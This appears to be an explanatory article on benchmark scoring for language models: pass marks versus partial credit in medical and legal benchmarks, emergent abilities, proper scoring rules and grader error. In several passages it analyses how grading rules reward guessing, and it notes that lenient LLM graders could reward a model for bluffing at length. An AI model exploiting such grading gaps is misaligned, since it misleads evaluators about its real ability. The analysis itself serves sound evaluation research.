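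By these definitions, "I don't know" would earn between −4 and −2, and an answer with factual errors between 0 and 2. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the grading may encourage guessing. The incentive could be even stronger than under plain accuracy, where a model gains nothing from an answer it knows is wrong. However, the grader could also judge a completely wrong answer unhelpful and give it the same grade as an abstention. Abstaining would make no sense anyway on many of the tasks, such as writing an essay.

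*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a pass mark with partial credit. The benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. A response that meets fewer than 10 criteria scores zero, and one that meets s ≥ 10 criteria scores (s − 9)/21. Meeting 10 criteria therefore earns 4.8%, and meeting all 30 earns 100%.

To set the mark, physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases and other physicians graded them. These answers met 10.2 criteria on average, which Zheng and colleagues rounded to 10. The median was 9, so at least half of the answers would have scored zero.

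Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, counts a benchmark task as complete only if the agent's work meets every criterion. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks with about 60 criteria each. In one, which has 57 criteria, an agent reads the contracts of a company that is about to be sold and reports on every clause that a change of owner would trigger. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal or surface after it closes.

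### What a pass mark rewards

Suppose an essay needs 70 out of 100 to pass. The table compares four writers. Two of them each get a fixed grade, and the other two each get one of two grades with equal probability.

| Grades | Average grade | Pass rate, mark of 60 | Pass rate, mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 65 | 65 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 or 75 | 52.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Always 71 | 71 | 100% | 100% |
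| 69 or 100 | 84.5 | 100% | 50% |

The writer who always gets 65 never passes, while the one who gets 30 or 75 passes half the time with a much lower average. A developer who chose between two such models by pass rate would keep the one with the worse average. Among writers who can reliably pass, pass rate favors consistency instead. A writer who always gets 71 has a higher pass rate than one with an even chance of 69 or 100, and improving on the 71 would not raise it. Lowering the pass mark to 60 moves the first writer from last place to joint first.

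Partial credit above the mark removes only some of these incentives. Under Zheng and colleagues' formula, credit rises evenly above the mark, so a model that is sure to stay there has no reason to gamble or play safe. But a response that is certain to meet 9 criteria scores zero, while one with an equal chance of meeting 4 or 14 averages 12%, so gambling can still raise a model's expected score. In their results, 2,608 of 27,500 responses met 8 or 9 criteria and scored zero.

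Harvey's rule also rewards guessing. If a criterion requires a fact that the agent is unsure of, the agent fails the whole task whether it omits the fact or gets it wrong. As with plain accuracy, a guess therefore never scores worse than admitting doubt.

An all-or-nothing rule is the right measure if incomplete work has no value. Harvey kept the rule in a later test of contract negotiation because it considers this the best way to distinguish effective agents from those not ready for autonomous legal work. But Grupen and colleagues also expect lawyers to delegate work to agents and review the results. A lawyer who reviews every draft anyway may save hours with a memo that meets 56 of 57 criteria, if the gap is easy to find.

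### How much the cutoff changes the results

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) runs Harvey's benchmark on 120 private tasks and publishes both measures. The table shows the five models that met the most criteria on 19 November 2026, ranked by tasks passed.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| Muse Wonder | 96.0% | 23.8% |
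| Muse Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% |

Judged by the first column, agents seem nearly able to do a lawyer's job, but judged by the second, they usually fail. The order also changes, with Muse Ember fifth by criteria and tied for second by tasks. But with only 120 tasks, each pass rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so chance could easily explain the order of these five.

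A pass mark that is too high can't rank weak models. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that 13 of 28 models passed no task when Artificial Analysis first ran the benchmark in July. The leader, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the criteria but passed 14.2% of the tasks.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, also gives a task zero if the work contains a material hallucination, an invention that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top 15, but averages 1.68 such hallucinations per task and scores 8.9%. Astra for Law 6.2 meets 94.4%, averages 0.03 hallucinations and has the highest score, 20.8%. Artificial Analysis also reports how often work misses at most one or two criteria, so readers can see how much the scores depend on requiring work to meet every criterion.

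In Zheng and colleagues' medical evaluation, the pass mark hardly affected the ranking of the 11 models. The study's score put them in practically the same order as the plain share of criteria met. The same five models stayed at the top with the mark anywhere between 6 and 16 criteria. A simple pass rate at 10 criteria changed only one of the top three.

The absolute scores changed much more. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9%, and the other models had similar gaps. Zheng and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that many responses collect scattered points without reaching the mark, but the formula alone would produce a gap of this size. A model that met 52.1% of the criteria in every case would never fall below the mark, yet it would score 31.6%.

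Cutoffs can also distort research on uncertainty. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of estimating how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. To test such methods, researchers need to know which answers are right, and many use automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer. One measure, ROUGE-L, grades an answer from 0 to 1 according to how many words it shares, in the same order, with the reference. An answer counts as right if its grade is above a cutoff.

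Santilli and colleagues had people mark 450 answers and measured how well each automatic marking method agreed with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Against one of the human markers, ROUGE-L scored 46 with a cutoff of 0.1, 21 with 0.3, and 0 with 0.5, which several earlier studies had used. A bad cutoff can give nearly every answer the same label, and the best cutoff varied with the task and the length of the answers. A language model acting as judge scored 85, about the same as a second human marker. The ranking of the eight uncertainty methods changed with the marking method and the cutoff, so some published comparisons may reflect how the answers were marked more than how well the uncertainty methods work.

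### Do abilities appear suddenly?

All-or-nothing scores can make steady progress look sudden. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps came from the choice of metric. In their addition example, described by Quanta Magazine, larger models improved gradually when the metrics gave credit for partly correct sums.

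The effect arises because the probabilities multiply. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability r, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability r⁵. As r rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. With 60 criteria, as in a typical Harvey task, raising the chance of meeting each one from 95% to 99% would raise the pass rate from 5% to 55%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the score rises smoothly with model size but the metric jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff.

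Other researchers found evidence of tipping points that remained when the metric changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Accuracy, the probability given to the right option and the Brier score all began to improve only after the model's prediction error in training had fallen below a certain level. This is a weaker claim than a sudden leap, because performance can rise gradually after a tipping point.

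*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random seed used for training. On an addition task, the results still fell into separate clusters when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the error on the worst-predicted token of the answer. This measure has no cutoff, so a cutoff can't have created those clusters. But it still resembles all-or-nothing marking, because a single badly predicted token determines the score.

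Part of the dispute is about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide whether an ability was emergent. An ability would have failed that test if four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks, that it considers discontinuous under any metric. Still, a jump in a pass rate is weak evidence of a jump in ability unless it also appears on a graded measure.

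### Proper scores for predicted grades

A model can predict the grade its work will get, and a proper score can reward an honest prediction. Put the grade Y on a scale from 0 to 1, and let m be its expected value in the model's view. If the model reports q, its expected squared error is

(q − m)² + variance of Y

The variance doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is q = m. The log loss for grades is −Y ln q − (1 − Y) ln(1 − q), where lower is better. Its expected value is −m ln q − (1 − m) ln(1 − q), which is also lowest at q = m. These are the yes-or-no formulas with the expected grade in place of the probability. An evaluator could use them to score an agent's claims about its own work even on tasks with partial credit.

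An expected grade leaves out the risk. The writer who gets 30 or 75 should report 52.5, and so should one who always gets exactly 52.5, although only the first ever passes at 70. To capture the difference, an evaluator can ask for the probability of every grade and use the ranked probability score. It works like the continuous ranked probability score for numeric answers, but with a limited number of grades:

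RPS = Σ (F(k) − 1[Y ≤ k])²

Here F(k) is the predicted probability of grade k or lower, 1[Y ≤ k] is 1 if the actual grade is k or lower and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all cutoffs between grades. Each term is a Brier score for one possible pass mark, so reporting honest probabilities is again best, and any other set of probabilities does worse at at least one cutoff.

The ranked probability score takes the order of the grades into account. Suppose a response gets 7–8 on WildBench's scale, which has five bands. One prediction gave 50% to that band and 50% to the band just below, 5–6. Another gave 50% to the right band and 50% to the lowest, 1–2. The log score and the ordinary Brier score are the same for both predictions, because both gave the same probability to the right band and put the rest on a single wrong one. The ranked probability score is 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the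 second, where lower is better, because the second also gave the response only a 50% chance of scoring above 2 and above 4.

As before, these scores measure only how accurately a model predicts its grades, so a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and predicting a grade of zero. Evaluators therefore have to report the grades as well.

Combining the two takes more care with grades than with right-or-wrong answers. If the squared error is subtracted from the grade, as RLCR does for correctness, an honest model's expected reward is m minus the variance of Y. The model can't gain by producing work that is certain to get zero, because the variance is never larger than m. But the gamble between 0.30 and 0.75 would get an average reward of 0.47, less than a dependable 0.50, although its average grade is higher. The reward therefore favours dependable work over slightly better but riskier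 work, a preference that only some users share.

### Graders who make mistakes

A model that states its confidence is really predicting the verdict, and the verdict may be wrong. Suppose a grader flips a share e of its verdicts at random, in both directions. An answer with probability p of being right then has the following probability of being marked right:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 10% of verdicts are flipped, an answer that is 95% likely to be right has an 86% chance of being marked right, so the best report under any strictly proper score is 86%. A model that honestly reports 95% looks nine points overconfident. Even a model that is certain gets its best expected score by reporting 90%. If the evaluator knows the error rate from a sample of carefully checked answers, they can reverse the calculation and recover the 95%.

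Santilli and colleagues show that random marking errors make AUROC noisier and may pull it towards 0.5, the value for guessing, but do not systematically favour any method of estimating uncertainty. Errors correlated with the confidence estimates are worse. ROUGE-L tends to mark down long answers, and some uncertainty methods give long answers a low probability simply because they contain more words. Under such marking, answer length alone competed well with real uncertainty methods as an uncertainty estimate, but it came last when a language model did the marking. Language models also make systematic marking errors. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which would reward a model for bluffing at length.

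Experts disagree when grading the same work. When two groups of physicians applied Zheng and colleagues' criteria to the same responses, their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.1, the main grader, was stricter than both groups. Over 82,500 decisions, it marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Physicians graded the answers that set the pass mark, so the models face a harder test than the physicians did. On average, a response must meet about 14 criteria by the physicians' count to meet 10 by GPT-5.1's.

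An all-or-nothing rule magnifies small grading errors. If a judge wrongly fails one criterion in 100, independently each time, a perfect response to a task with 60 criteria passes only 55% of the time. Vals AI averages the pass rates from two judges and Artificial Analysis averages them from three, which reduces noise but leaves this bias in place. If three such judges instead decided each criterion by majority vote and their mistakes were independent, a perfect response would pass 98% of the time. Faulty criteria do even more damage, because a single unsolvable criterion makes its task impossible to pass under correct grading. Harvey removed 17 such criteria from the private tasks for the version that Vals AI now uses.

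### Confidence in long answers

A single grade or confidence for a long answer doesn't tell the reader which parts to check. Some rubrics directly reward expressions of doubt. Under the general criteria that guided Zheng and colleagues' physicians, an answer should use probabilistic or conditional wording where there is real uncertainty, and should not present probable conclusions as certain. A grader can check that an answer includes the word "probably", but not whether the model is right 60% or 95% of the time when it uses that word. Kalai and colleagues score answers only as right, wrong or abstentions, and leave phrases such as "I would guess" to future work.

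A more exact method is to have the model state a probability beside each factual sentence, check each sentence and average the Brier scores. Honest probabilities give the best expected score for any fixed set of sentences, but the model also chooses what to write. Five claims with an honest confidence of 70% have an expected average of 0.21. Adding five obvious truths at 100% halves that average to 0.105 without helping the reader. To prevent padding, the evaluator can list in advance the points that a good answer should cover, score only the claims about those points and give no credit for missing points. With RLCR's reward, an honest claim that has probability p of being true has an expected reward of p², so including an uncertain but relevant claim always has a higher expected reward than leaving it out.

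Sentence-level probabilities also don't determine the chance that the whole answer is free of errors. If ten claims each have a 90% chance of being true, nine are true on average. The chance that all ten are true is 35% if the claims are independent, but 90% if they all depend only on whether the same document is genuine. A lawyer who needs a memo with no mistakes should ask the model separately for the probability that the whole memo is correct, which an evaluator can score with a Brier score.
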